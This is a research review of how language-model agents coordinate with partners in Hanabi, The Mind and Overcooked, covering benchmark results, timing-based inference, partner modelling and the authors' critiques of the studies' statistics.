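The extra material in Sherlock helped most reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini gained about 2.7 points on average, though o4-mini gained only 0.6. All but one of the non-reasoning models did worse, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 4.1 points. Ramesh and colleagues found that these models could follow a simple rule such as "always play the safe move" but often went wrong when asked to calculate probabilities.

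To see which parts of the prompt mattered, Ramesh and colleagues had Grok-3-mini play the same five-player shuffle ten times with each of several prompts. It averaged 12.2 when given only the game state and 14.5 with the prompt from an earlier benchmark, SPIN-Bench, which lists the possible cards. It averaged 15.4 with the SPIN-Bench prompt without those lists, and 16.1 with the full Sherlock prompt. The lists don't seem to have helped by themselves, although differences of about a point could be due to chance in so few runs.

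When the models had to keep their own notes, o3 scored 1.2 points lower, Grok-3-mini 2.1 lower, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each about 3.7 lower. Ramesh and colleagues also had o4-mini grade the notes from five-player games against the true state of knowledge, on a scale from 0 to 1. Grok-3-mini's notes scored 0.46 and o4-mini's own scored 0.25, so both models often had the record wrong before they considered what a partner might mean.

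Some errors did not involve partners. In one game, a model tried to play a green 5 on a stack that stood at 2 because it expected to gain three points, although the prompt included the rule that cards must be played in order.

The best models scored at roughly the lower quartile of 80,699 human games that Ramesh and colleagues collected from the website BoardGameGeek. This comparison slightly overstates the models' performance because it uses the best model for each team size. Specialised programs remained well ahead. Those that search through possible continuations score above 23 in self-play, and R3D2, a learner designed to handle any team size, scores at least 20 with two to four players and about 18 with five.

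### Mixed teams

Ramesh and colleagues also used the Mycroft setup to test teams with one Grok-3-mini agent and the rest o4-mini. All-Grok-3-mini teams averaged 14.9, all-o4-mini teams averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. Even in five-player teams, where Grok-3-mini took only a fifth of the turns, it raised the score by about 1.7 points.

The mixed teams' results differ sharply from those of the Simplified Action Decoder, whose score collapsed when it played with unfamiliar partners. They make sense if each player mostly contributes its own skill and few plays rely on a private code. But Ramesh and colleagues tested only one pair of models, and models can make incompatible assumptions, as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did in the small variant of Hanabi that Hayler and colleagues used.

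### Understanding a hint and acting on it

Players could score well by counting carefully as well as by understanding their partners. *LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measured understanding more directly by collecting three statements for each hint. The player who gave the hint wrote the reason for it and a prediction of how the receiver would interpret it, and the receiver wrote an interpretation. Another language model then graded how well the interpretation matched the reason and how well the prediction matched the interpretation.

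Liang and colleagues tested 14 models in five-player teams, with 30 to 50 games per model. Scores correlated more strongly with how well receivers understood the reasons for hints (0.76) than with how well models predicted the receiver's interpretation (0.58). Liang and colleagues conclude that developers should prioritize models' ability to interpret their partners accurately.

That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. With only 14 models, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.4 to 0.9 for the stronger correlation and 0.1 to 0.85 for the weaker one, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. More capable models may also be better at both explaining hints and playing cards, without one skill causing the other. And because every team consisted of copies of one model, a receiver could guess the reason for a hint partly by considering why it would have given that hint itself.

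Some models understood hints but still played poorly. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B were graded almost equally on understanding the reasons for hints, at 81.7 and 82.3 out of 100, but Llama's game score was 7.2 out of 100 and Qwen's was 22.9. This resembles the belief-action gap in the repeated games, although the grades here measure written explanations rather than beliefs about particular cards.

Scores also depend heavily on the test setup. DeepSeek R1 had the top score in Liang and colleagues' tests, 30 out of 100, or 7.5 on Hanabi's usual 25-point scale. In two-player games, the same model scored 6 out of 25 on SPIN-Bench but 14.2 with a simple prompt in Ramesh and colleagues' tests. Liang and colleagues used larger teams, but that probably doesn't explain their low figure, because R1 did not show the usual decline as teams grew in Ramesh and colleagues' tests.

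Ramesh and colleagues point out that SPIN-Bench did not report how many games or which shuffles it used. SPIN-Bench's prompt is probably not the whole explanation, since Grok-3-mini did better with that prompt than with the bare game state. DeepSeek's models also sometimes replied in the wrong format, so how a test handles invalid replies could make a large difference.

Plays can provide better evidence than written explanations. Fukushima and colleagues paired several language models with a rule-based program that treats hints as signals to play or discard. In 50 games, GPT-5.4 discarded on more than half its turns and played only 158 cards, while its partner played 391. In 96% of GPT-5.4's plays, the hints and visible cards already guaranteed success. GPT-5.4-mini was just as cautious when it reasoned step by step.

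Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini made 56 uncertain plays, and 77% of them failed. The expected failure rate based only on the literal content of the hints was similar, at 72%, so the model gained nothing measurable from what its partner's hints implied.

GPT-5.4's own hints were more useful. Its partner's plays failed 18.7% of the time, compared with the 43.3% expected from the hints' literal content, so GPT-5.4's choice of hints depended on the hidden cards in a way the partner could exploit. It may simply have tended to hint at playable cards. GPT-5.4 could give useful hints, like Alice in the earlier example, but it rarely took the chance that Bob takes. The experiment cannot show whether it missed the implied meaning or understood it and chose not to risk a life. Most games also stopped after 30 rounds, and Fukushima and colleagues used only one prompt design.

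### Training a small model on recorded games

Ramesh and colleagues also tried to teach Hanabi to Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters that does not reason at length before answering. They first trained it to imitate recorded replies by o3 and Grok-3-mini, which raised its score by about 21%. It learned to hint 1s early and play them, but became overconfident and lost some four- and five-player games early.

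Reinforcement learning worked much better. Ramesh and colleagues used about 6,000 positions from o3's games, for which a language model had rated each legal move between −1 and 1. Qwen generated 16 replies for each position, and training made it more likely to give replies that chose highly rated moves. The model doesn't have to play whole games during training, but it can learn only what the ratings reward.

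Ramesh and colleagues tested Qwen on shuffles that did not appear in the training data. Its average score rose from about 4.8 to 12.3 with the Sherlock prompt and from about 1.7 to 8.3 in Mycroft. It still scored about three points below o4-mini in both setups, but with the Sherlock prompt it overtook GPT-4.1, the best of the non-reasoning models.

Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. In the group guessing game that Riedl used, in which ten agents must make their numbers add up to a hidden target, the success rate rose from about 61% to 72%. On questions about the order of events in long texts, accuracy rose by 1.6 points for the shortest texts and 6.4 points for the longest. Instruction-following improved slightly, and mathematics scores hardly changed.

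Agents in the guessing game never see one another's moves, so better performance there might come from tracking feedback and following instructions more reliably rather than from understanding partners.

### Late-2026 models that write the strategy as a program

The models in Ramesh and colleagues' tests are now old. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in two-player Hanabi. Each model wrote a program to play the game instead of choosing each move itself, and had up to two hours to test the program against itself and revise it. Their instructions were to aim for good results with partners that other agents had developed independently.

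Each model wrote six programs in separate sessions, with differently worded prompts. In some sessions, Chirra and colleagues supplied a guide to the basic conventions of the H-Group, a community of Hanabi players. They then paired the programs with one another, with bots trained on human games, and with a bot that follows the H-Group conventions.

| Two-player scores out of 25 | Own copy | Separately made version | Bots trained on human games | H-Group bot |
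|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.9 | 18.7 | 15.5 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with guide | 18.6 | 18.3 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.7 | 19.4 | 17.0 | 12.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with guide | 21.5 | 21.1 | 17.9 | 20.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with guide | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |

Chirra and colleagues gave a team no points if it lost all three lives, a stricter rule than Ramesh and colleagues used. The human pairs in Fukushima and colleagues' online games averaged 18.5 points under the same rule. The best programs therefore outscore the older models and the average of those human pairs, though programs have the advantage of never miscounting or forgetting a hint.

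The off-belief learner coordinated almost perfectly with separately trained versions of itself but scored only 5.2 with the H-Group bot. Agents that all avoid arbitrary conventions can work well together and still fail with a partner that relies on conventions. The mixed team probably lost many games outright, because a bot that treats hints as instructions will misplay if its partner chooses hints for other reasons.

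The guide helped most when the partner was the H-Group bot, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 7.4 to 18.5, but it lowered Sol's score when Sol played with a copy of itself. The guide did not clearly help with the bots trained on human games, and Fable's average with them fell slightly.

Even without the guide, Fable and Astra did far better with the H-Group bot than the off-belief learner did. They may have known some of the conventions already. In a quiz, the four models earned 83% to 89% of the points for recalling the H-Group rules but correctly answered only 42% to 75% of the questions that required applying the rules to a position. They also chose the rules for their programs in advance and could test them, which is easier than working out a partner's meaning in the middle of a game.

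The programs still scored a few points below the specialised learners in self-play. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write code that updates beliefs over a long history of moves, so they trained a neural network through self-play and penalised it for departing from the moves Astra's program would choose. The network averaged 24.3 when paired with a copy of itself and 22.0 with the H-Group bot, slightly more than the 21.1 the bot scores with its own copy.

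## The Mind: using silence and delay as evidence

Unlike Hanabi, The Mind, a card game published in 2018, doesn't let players give each other hints. They can't talk or gesture, and there are no turns, so a player can learn about a partner's hand only from what the partner plays and how long the partner waits. In *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026) had people and language models play a two-player version with scripted partners.

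The game has ten levels. Each player receives one card on level 1, two on level 2, and so on, for a total of 55 cards each. Every level uses a fresh deck numbered 1 to 100. The pair must play all their cards in ascending order. Each player sees their own cards, the pile and the number of cards their partner has left, and may play their lowest card at any time. Playing a card while the partner holds a lower one counts as an error, and the game then plays the partner's lower cards automatically.

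Suppose Alice holds 23 and Bob holds 61. Alice should play first, but neither of them knows that. If both wait longer for higher cards, Alice will play while Bob is still waiting. But Bob can interpret her silence only if he knows roughly how fast she plays. After ten seconds of silence, a quick player probably has no low card, while a slow one may be about to play a 25. Bob therefore has to infer both Alice's lowest card, which changes each time she plays, and her tempo, which is closer to a lasting disposition.

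### Waiting in proportion and updating on the silence

The *linear* player waits in proportion to the gap between its lowest card, a, and the last card played, c:

wait = τ × (a − c).

The tempo τ is the number of seconds per unit of card value. At τ = 0.5, a player with a 40 waits 10 seconds after a 20. Two linear players with exactly the same tempo never make an error. But if the other player holds a 50 and has a tempo of 0.3, it plays after 9 seconds, just before the 40.

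The linear player learns nothing about its partner's cards from the silence. The *Bayesian* player keeps a belief about the partner's lowest card, k, and revises it as the seconds pass:

P(k | silent for t seconds) ∝ P(silent for t seconds | k) × P(k).

P(k) comes from counting the cards that the partner could still hold. If the partner has one card left, every unseen card is equally likely. If it has several, its lowest card is more likely to be a low one. For the middle term, Yang and colleagues use

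P(silent for t seconds | k) = exp[−(t / (τ(k − c)))^γ].

A partner with a high card is likely to stay silent for longer. Setting γ to 2 makes a partner increasingly likely to play the longer it has waited. The Bayesian player plays its own lowest card as soon as it is at least 85% confident that the partner's lowest card is higher.

For example, suppose the last card was 20, the player holds a 40, and the partner's only card is equally likely to be 30, 50 or 80. At a tempo of 0.5, six seconds of silence change the belief like this:

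| Partner's card | Belief before | Chance of six seconds' silence | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 33% | 24% | 12% |
| 50 | 33% | 85% | 42% |
| 80 | 33% | 96% | 47% |

The player started 67% confident that its 40 was the lower card and is now 88% confident. It passed the 85% threshold after about 5.3 seconds, while a linear player would have waited 10 seconds.

On level 1, the same formulas make the Bayesian player faster than the linear player with low and middle cards but slower with high ones. It plays any card up to 15 immediately, because at least 85 of the 99 cards its partner could hold are higher, while the linear player would wait 7.5 seconds with a 15. With a 50, the Bayesian player waits about 22 seconds and the linear player 25. With an 80, the Bayesian player would wait about 75 seconds and the linear player only 40, although the partner will usually have played by then.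 On level 10, the partner holds ten cards, one of which is probably low, so the Bayesian player opens immediately only with a 1 or a 2.

It also models the partner rather crudely, as a noisy linear player whose waiting time depends only on the gap, and ignores the possibility that the partner is drawing conclusions from its silence too. Yang and colleagues leave this recursive reasoning for future work.

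### Learning a partner's tempo

Some of the scripted partners also adjust their tempo, which Yang and colleagues call calibration. After each play, such a partner divides the time since the previous card by the gap between the two cards, then moves its estimate part of the way toward the result:

new τ = 0.7 × old τ + 0.3 × (seconds waited / gap).

If its tempo is 0.5 and the other player lays a 40 on a 20 after six seconds, the observed tempo is 0.3 and the new estimate is 0.44. After five plays at that pace, the estimate is about 0.33.

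A player can use this rule to slow a partner down. If the player pauses for one second per unit of card value, a partner with a tempo of 0.5 will slow to 0.65. One participant reported trying this by pausing between cards, which is an example of acting for an observer.

### What people infer from each other's delays

Outside such games, a delay is often a by-product of thinking. People decide slowly when two options seem about equally good, so a slow choice suggests a weak preference. *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2023) studied this in bargaining. A buyer who valued an item at 60 took longer on average to reject a price of 40 than a buyer who valued it at 50, because the first buyer was giving up more. Sellers who could see the timing lowered their price less after a slow rejection. Buyers sped up when they knew that sellers were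 watching, but their timing still revealed information.

The pattern also appears outside the laboratory, on eBay, where buyers and sellers take hours longer to reject good offers than bad ones, according to *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information*. But Konovalov and Krajbich found little sign that participants used timing when they could see it from the start but nothing drew their attention to it.

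The meaning of a delay also depends on who is deciding. *A rational model of people’s inferences about others’ preferences* (Gates, Callaway and colleagues, 2021) found that participants inferred a stronger preference from a faster choice, but drew weaker conclusions when they knew the person was being careless. A player of The Mind similarly has to allow for a partner's tempo. A pause may also have nothing to do with the decision. *People Reconstruct Others’ Cognitive Processes by Representing Their Minds as Computational Systems* (Berke, Sterling and colleagues, 2026) found that people make graded judgements about whether someone was distracted, and that a Bayesian model captures them well.

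People seem to be less than ideal at inferring others' preferences from timing alone. In *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* (Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues, 2024), 46 observers estimated how selfish each person was after watching 12 decisions about dividing points between that person and someone else. Their final estimates correlated with the true preferences at 0.84 when they saw the choices and at 0.41 when they saw only how long each choice took. They learned almost as well as an ideal Bayesian observer from choices, but fell well short of one when they saw only times, and a simpler trial-and-error model then described their learning better.

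### Three kinds of player

Yang and colleagues used five scripted partners: linear and Bayesian players, each with and without calibration, and a random player with a 50% chance of playing each second. The linear and Bayesian partners all started with a tempo of 0.5. The study used the same ten sets of hands with each partner, giving 50 combinations.

Three people played each combination, for a total of 150. Each person played one full game through a web page and could earn a bonus for playing quickly and accurately. The experimenters didn't pair people with each other, because they wanted to be sure who was adapting to whom.

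Three computer-use agents, based on Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra, played each combination once. A *computer-use agent* is a language model that looks at screenshots and operates a computer as a person would. The three agents used the same web page and instructions as the people, and the clock kept running while they worked out what to do.

Ten models, including the same three, played through text instead. In the main version, a program described the state of the game at every simulated second, including how long the model had been waiting, and the model replied PLAY or WAIT. The game paused until the model replied, so a model could reason for a minute without any game time passing.

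### Success and speed

Success is the share of all 110 cards that the pair laid without error. The best text-prompted models matched people on this measure, and some were more accurate and faster than people were in their most efficient games. But Yang and colleagues warn against comparing the speeds directly, because people played in real time and the models in simulated time.

Under the same timing conditions as people, the computer-use agents could match people's accuracy but took much longer to finish. Yang and colleagues doubt that slow processing is the only reason, because with certain partners the agents hesitated no longer than people did. They suggest that the agents waited longer in order to be more accurate. That may explain part of the delay, but the comparison doesn't separate the time an agent chose to wait from the time it needed to read the screen and click.

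In this game an unintended delay also misleads the partner. Suppose an agent with a card 10 above the pile means to wait 5 seconds but takes another 5 seconds to act. At a tempo of 0.5, a partner would expect a 10-second wait from a card 20 above the pile, and may play a card between the two. Calibration corrects this only partly, because the partner multiplies every gap by a larger number when it should add a fixed delay.

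All three kinds of player generally did best with Bayesian partners. Yang and colleagues suggest that people and models may expect a partner to behave in a Bayesian way. A simpler explanation is that the Bayesian partners play better. The two players share a score, so a partner that times its own cards well will raise it whatever the other player expects.

### Which strategy fits the play

To find out how each player used time, Yang and colleagues fitted six statistical models to every game: the four linear and Bayesian strategies, random play, and a constant wait that ignores the cards. When the player went first, they computed how probable each model made the timing of that play. When the partner went first, they computed the probability that the player would still have been waiting. They compared the fits with the Akaike information criterion,

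AIC = 2K − 2 log L,

where L is the probability of the record under the best-fitting settings and K is the number of adjustable settings. The lowest value wins. The constant-wait model has two settings and the Bayesian model without calibration has four, so the Bayesian model wins only if it makes the record at least e², or about 7.4, times as probable.

The strategy that best fitted people's behavior depended on their partner. It was a constant wait with random partners and with linear partners that did not calibrate, and a Bayesian strategy with the rest. Each model's best-fitting strategy mostly stayed the same across partners. It was Bayesian for most of the larger models and random for the smaller ones. Llama 3.1 70B looked linear, and the computer-use agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna seemed to wait a constant time.

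A good fit to the Bayesian strategy does not show that a player computes probabilities. The strategy only has to fit better than five other candidates, and it may still describe the player poorly. Someone who waits longer for higher cards, opens quickly with very low ones and grows impatient during long silences could leave a similar record without representing the partner's hand. The fitted version is also looser than the scripted one. Instead of an 85% threshold, it has a rate of playing that rises with confidence, so it can fit many kinds of hesitation. When Yang and colleagues used a different criterion with a heavier penalty for extra settings, the best-fitting strategy stayed the same in 80% of games, and the changes favoured the simpler random and linear models.

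Participants' accounts of their own play don't settle the question. Of the 150 participants, 35 said they waited longer for higher cards and 33 said they paid attention to their partner's timing. One of them wrote that if the partner did not play "in a reasonable time", their own card was probably lower, which is the Bayesian argument in ordinary words. But 72 gave no answer, gave an uninformative one, or appealed to intuition.

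Sobotka and colleagues read beliefs from Llama's internal state, but there is no such evidence for the language models playing The Mind. The Bayesian result describes how their decisions to play varied with the cards and the silence.

### Who adapts to a partner

Yang and colleagues divided each game into tenths and looked for trends in accuracy and hesitation, measured as the waiting time divided by the gap between cards. People's accuracy rose with all five partners, most clearly with the linear partner that did not calibrate. People became both faster and more accurate with two partners. No model did so with more than one partner, and most gained accuracy by slowing down or gained speed by making more errors.

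The hesitation measure penalizes slow players. The average gap between neighbouring cards falls from about 34 on level 1 to about 5 on level 10. A player that always needs three seconds to act therefore hesitates for about 0.09 seconds per unit of card value on level 1 and 0.6 on level 10, even if it reads its partner equally well throughout. The statistical model includes a term for the hands dealt, which may remove some of this effect.

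The error analysis is easier to interpret. For games with partners that calibrate, Yang and colleagues attributed each error to whoever played too early, then compared each player's errors in the first and last thirds of their 55 cards.

| Player and partner | Error rate, first third | Error rate, last third |
|---|---|---|
| People with linear partner | 18.8% | 12.6% |
| People with Bayesian partner | 14.6% | 10.7% |
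| GPT-6 with linear partner | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| GPT-6 with Bayesian partner | 10.0% | 7.2% |

Both human improvements are larger than chance would readily explain. The partners' error rates changed by less than 1.5 percentage points, so the people seem to have done the adapting. Yang and colleagues conclude that GPT-6 adapted only to a limited extent.

GPT-6 had less room to improve, however, because its error rate at the beginning was already lower than people's at the end. With the Bayesian partner, its error rate fell by 28%, close to the 27% fall for people. It also played only 10 games with each partner, compared with 30 for people. A third of its cards over those games is about 183, so the fall from 10.0% to 7.2% is roughly five errors. These figures can't show that it adapts to a Bayesian partner less than people do.

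The result with the linear partner is harder to explain away. People's errors fell by a third, while GPT-6's hardly changed. GPT-6 could have made fewer, because a player that matched a linear partner's tempo exactly would make almost no errors. But the game rewards speed as much as accuracy, so a player might reasonably accept some errors to finish sooner.

The design may also have hidden some adaptation. The text prompts showed only the five most recent plays, and Yang and colleagues label their computer-use agents separately, so the GPT-6 figures appear to come from the text version. Five plays are enough to estimate a tempo, because they carry 83% of the weight in the scripted partners' own estimates. But a model that used them perfectly would be about as well calibrated on level 3 as on level 10, so its error rate would stay flat, as would the error rate of a model that ignored them.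 A person can keep learning from the whole game. A fairer test would give the model the full record, or switch the partner's tempo halfway through and see whether the model's errors rise and then fall.

### Counting prompts and tracking time

Yang and colleagues also changed how the text prompts presented time. In some versions they asked the model for a decision every half or quarter of a second instead of every second, and in another they asked it to name a waiting time in seconds. Two other versions did not mention seconds and gave only the number of times the model had chosen to wait, or a list of those choices.

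A player that tracked time would wait about equally long in all the versions that used seconds. The models did not, although the larger ones were more consistent. The models often seemed to respond to the number of requests rather than the time elapsed. A model that plays a card on the tenth request waits ten seconds if requests come every second, but only two and a half if they come every quarter of a second.

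This can happen even if the model isn't counting. If it has a 10% chance of answering PLAY at each request, it will also wait for ten requests on average. To keep the same average waiting time when requests come four times as often, it would have to lower that chance to 2.5%. Each decision may look sensible by itself, but the total waiting time depends on how often the program sends requests.

Some models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, played at similar times in the versions without seconds and in some of the versions with seconds. These models may therefore have been treating the wait as just another number to compare with the gap between cards. That is enough to play the text version well, because the program keeps the time and the scripted partner treats each WAIT as one second when no seconds are given.

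Real deadlines show more clearly how counting turns differs from tracking time. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a GPT-5.1 model negotiate a job contract. With a limit of five to nine turns, they reached a deal at least 98% of the time. With a limit of four to six minutes and no clock, they did so 4% of the time, and telling them the remaining time at every turn raised this to 32%. Repeated reminders to act with urgency, without numbers, led to even more deals. So the model failed partly because it had no clock, and partly because it often didn't change its behaviour even when it knew how little time was left.

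Other tests also suggest that models judge time poorly. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), models overestimated how long their own tasks would take by a factor of four to seven. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested whether models know when old information needs checking again. Telling the models how much time had passed brought their decisions at most 1 to 4% closer to people's. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic, arguing in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* that models can partly convert the amount of text in a conversation into an estimate of the time it took. This would be little help in The Mind, because nothing is written during the silence.

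Newer models can keep time well if they have a clock to consult. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to work on tasks for a set period. GPT-6 Astra typically missed the requested time by a factor of 1.2, and Claude Fable 5.1 by a factor of 2.9. When the agents estimated afterwards how long a run had taken, removing the time information from the record made Astra's typical error 2.5 times as large. Whether Astra would keep a steady tempo in The Mind is unknown, because Yang and colleagues tested its text version only with one-second prompts, to save money.

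## Shared kitchens and households: following a partner whose plan changes

Overcooked, a video game that researchers use to test teamwork, gives players more information about their partners than The Mind, where they have little except a partner's silence. Two cooks share a small kitchen and can watch each other's every step. They fetch onions, fill pots, collect dishes and serve soup, and both gain from every order they complete. They can't talk, so each has to work out from the other's movements who is fetching what. *TOM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of failed coordination in which two language-model agents each think only about their own plan, conclude that they should fetch a dish, and head for the same dispenser.

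The kitchen's layout determines how closely the cooks have to coordinate. In Cramped Room, they constantly get in each other's way. Coordination Ring arranges the stations around a loop, so the cooks have to circulate in the same direction, which is another version of the corridor problem. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates the cooks, and neither can finish a dish without handing things across. An agent can see the whole kitchen but not its partner's intended job, which may change every few seconds. A partner may also have a lasting preference, or disposition, such as washing plates and avoiding the stove.

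### Replies that arrive too late

Most of the games described so far pause until the model answers, but a real-time kitchen keeps running. *CoWork-X* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay in a burger-making version of Overcooked with 500 steps per episode. One agent, using the ReAct method, consulted Gemini 3 Pro every 25 steps, or about 20 times per episode. An episode took 182 seconds, so each consultation took roughly nine seconds. In a kitchen running at four steps a second, the model's answer would be based on a scene 36 steps old. An instruction to fetch a dish could arrive after the partner has already picked one up.

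The usual remedy is to combine a slow planner with a fast controller. The language model chooses a job, such as chopping lettuce, and ordinary code handles the walking and picking up. Lin and colleagues describe two earlier designs of this kind, HLA and DPT-Agent. They tested a version of DPT-Agent that also reasons about its partner's mind, and it still needed 71 seconds and about 30,000 tokens (word fragments a model reads and writes) per episode.

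CoWork-X uses the language model only between episodes. After each episode, the model reads a log of what went wrong and edits a file of cooking rules. During play the agents only run the file, so an episode takes 2.6 seconds and uses no tokens. Including the editing, an episode takes 160 seconds and uses about 22,000 tokens. CoWork-X averaged 96 points over 30 episodes, compared with 6 for DPT-Agent and 3 for ReAct.

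Lin and colleagues attribute the other agents' low scores largely to delay, but speed alone can't explain the difference. CoWork-X already ran without consulting the model in its first four episodes, but its rules were still poor and it scored between −40 and −60. It improved by carrying lessons from one episode to the next, which the other agents did not. These scores come from a single run, in which CoWork-X still fell to −50 in two of the last ten episodes.

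CoWork-X also has no unfamiliar partner, because both cooks run the same file. In one case, both kept reaching for the last piece of bread. The model changed the rule so that a cook treated bread as available only when there were at least two pieces, and the score rose from 160 to 180. The new rule works much like a convention, since each cook allows for the other without working out what the other is doing.

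### Deciding when to drop a plan

An agent that rarely consults its planner may continue a task that its partner has already made pointless. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) introduces BayesBeliefAgent, which is designed to avoid this. The agent plays a burrito-making version of Overcooked. A language model, usually GPT-4o, picks one of 27 skills, such as chopping or washing a plate, and controllers carry it out, normally until it is complete or 30 steps have passed.

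To follow its partner, the agent assigns a probability to each skill the partner might be carrying out. It starts with how often the partner seems to have completed each skill so far in the episode, adding one to every count so that no skill starts at zero. It then uses its own controller to estimate how probable the partner's recent moves would be under each skill, in effect assuming that the partner moves much as it would. It combines the two using Bayes' rule. This is inverse planning with skills in place of goals, and ordinary code does it without the language model.

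The agent adds the belief to the prompt whenever the language model chooses a new skill, and also uses it to decide when to interrupt a skill that is under way. Before each update, it computes how probable its partner's latest moves are under the partner skill it considers most likely. A probability below 0.04 counts as a contradiction. The agent then drops its own skill and consults the language model, but only if it had given that partner skill a probability of at least 65% and its estimate had stayed the same for three updates. It also waits at least six steps between interruptions. These conditions keep it from reacting to every odd step its partner takes.

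Suppose the partner has been cooking rice and the agent is on its way to wash a plate when the partner turns toward the sink. The probabilities below are illustrative, and for simplicity they cover only this move.

| Partner's skill | Belief before | Probability of the move | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking rice | 85% | 3% | 27% |
| Washing plates | 10% | 60% | 63% |
| Chopping meat | 5% | 20% | 10% |

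The agent was 85% confident that its partner was cooking rice, but the partner's step toward the sink had a probability of only 0.03 under that skill. Because of this contradiction, the agent stops, updates its belief and consults the language model, which can now choose to cook the rice. If the agent had updated its belief before checking for a contradiction, its best guess would have been that the partner was washing plates. A step toward the sink is quite probable under that guess, so the agent would have found no contradiction and carried on to the sink. It would also have carried on if it had been only 55% confident about the rice, because the rule ignores contradictions of weak estimates.

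The rule doesn't check whether the partner's change matters. If the agent had been assembling a burrito, it would still have interrupted itself, although assembly works equally well whether the partner cooks rice or washes plates. The fixed threshold is also easier to cross when there are more moves, because the agent multiplies their probabilities over as many as ten steps. Ten moves with a probability of 70% each have a joint probability of 0.028, which counts as a contradiction. The threshold therefore makes sense only if the controller assigns high probabilities to ordinary moves.

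### What the interruptions achieved

Goel and colleagues paired the agent with 12 partners they had trained to favour or avoid particular jobs. For four partners, the jobs were plating and washing (logistics); for another four, chopping and boiling rice (cooking); and for the last four, fetching mushrooms and rice (sourcing).

Riemer and colleagues measure the belief-action gap in lost reward. Goel and colleagues instead measure it as the share of decisions in which the agent has correctly identified its partner's skill but still chooses or continues a skill that doesn't complement it, out of all decisions in which the identification is correct. A fixed list defines which skills complement each other, and doing the same job as the partner never counts as complementary. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for BayesBeliefAgent and the second is for an agent that does not interrupt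 its skills.

| Per cent | Open | Ring | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's skill identified correctly | 79 / 78 | 71 / 71 | 61 / 60 |
| Belief-action gap | 20 / 41 | 28 / 38 | 42 / 47 |
| Complementary skill within three steps of a contradiction | 66 / 39 | 54 / 43 | 31 / 26 |
| Both doing the same job | 15 / 30 | 23 / 30 | 37 / 41 |

Both agents identified the partner's skill about equally well, so the other differences come from how they used that information. In the Open kitchen, interruptions halved both the belief-action gap and the duplicated work. In Forced Coordination, interruptions had little effect, and the five-point difference in the gap could be due to chance.

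It isn't entirely clear which agent the second figures come from. Goel and colleagues label it ProAgent, an earlier language-model agent, but the differences in the gap are identical to those they report for BayesBeliefAgent with interruptions switched off. If the figures come from that version, the comparison is a cleaner test, because the two agents differ only in whether they interrupt.

The next table shows average rewards, with the number of interruptions per episode in brackets. Hypothetical Minds, like ProAgent, is an earlier language-model agent, and it writes and revises guesses about its partner's strategy. The agents in the last three columns have the same belief in their prompts but interrupt under different conditions: every ten steps, whenever the partner finishes a skill or holds a relevant item, or when a second language model advises interrupting.

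| Kitchen and partners | BayesBeliefAgent | ProAgent | Hypothetical Minds | Every ten steps | Partner events | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, logistics | 1,533 (2.0) | 732 | 608 | 1,490 (43) | 1,510 (169) | 1,480 (119) |
| Open, cooking | 337 (1.8) | 388 | 369 | 515 (15) | 304 (50) | 403 (34) |
| Open, sourcing | 1,420 (3.0) | 549 | 480 | 1,395 (51) | 1,370 (115) | 1,400 (98) |
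| Ring, logistics | 663 (1.6) | 313 | 388 | 695 (67) | 629 (107) | 721 (97) |
| Ring, cooking | 231 (7.5) | 161 | 188 | 218 (76) | 202 (88) | 201 (111) |
| Ring, sourcing | 506 (9.3) | 271 | 275 | 416 (53) | 455 (111) | 558 (103) |

With logistics and sourcing partners, BayesBeliefAgent scored roughly twice as many points as ProAgent, or more. With cooking partners in the Open kitchen, it scored lower than both earlier agents, although Goel and colleagues write that it outperforms them in every layout. In Forced Coordination, it averaged between 9 and 18 points, and no language-model agent did well.

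Interrupting far more often earned about as much, so the main advantage of the contradiction test is that it saves time. At nine seconds per consultation, as in Lin and colleagues' ReAct runs, 119 interruptions would add about 18 minutes to an episode, while two would add 18 seconds. In the Open kitchen with cooking partners, though, interrupting every ten steps earned 50% more than waiting for a contradiction.

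Goel and colleagues also switched off parts of BayesBeliefAgent to see which mattered. In the Open kitchen with logistics partners, its reward was 1,405 when it could interrupt itself but its belief about its partner was left out of the language model's prompt. Its reward was 1,190 when the prompt included the belief but the agent could not interrupt itself. The agent thus seems to gain more from interrupting itself to reconsider than from having the belief in the prompt. However, rewards varied greatly between episodes. When the belief was already in the prompt, the gain from adding interruptions was clearly larger than chance only in the Open kitchen with logistics and sourcing partners.

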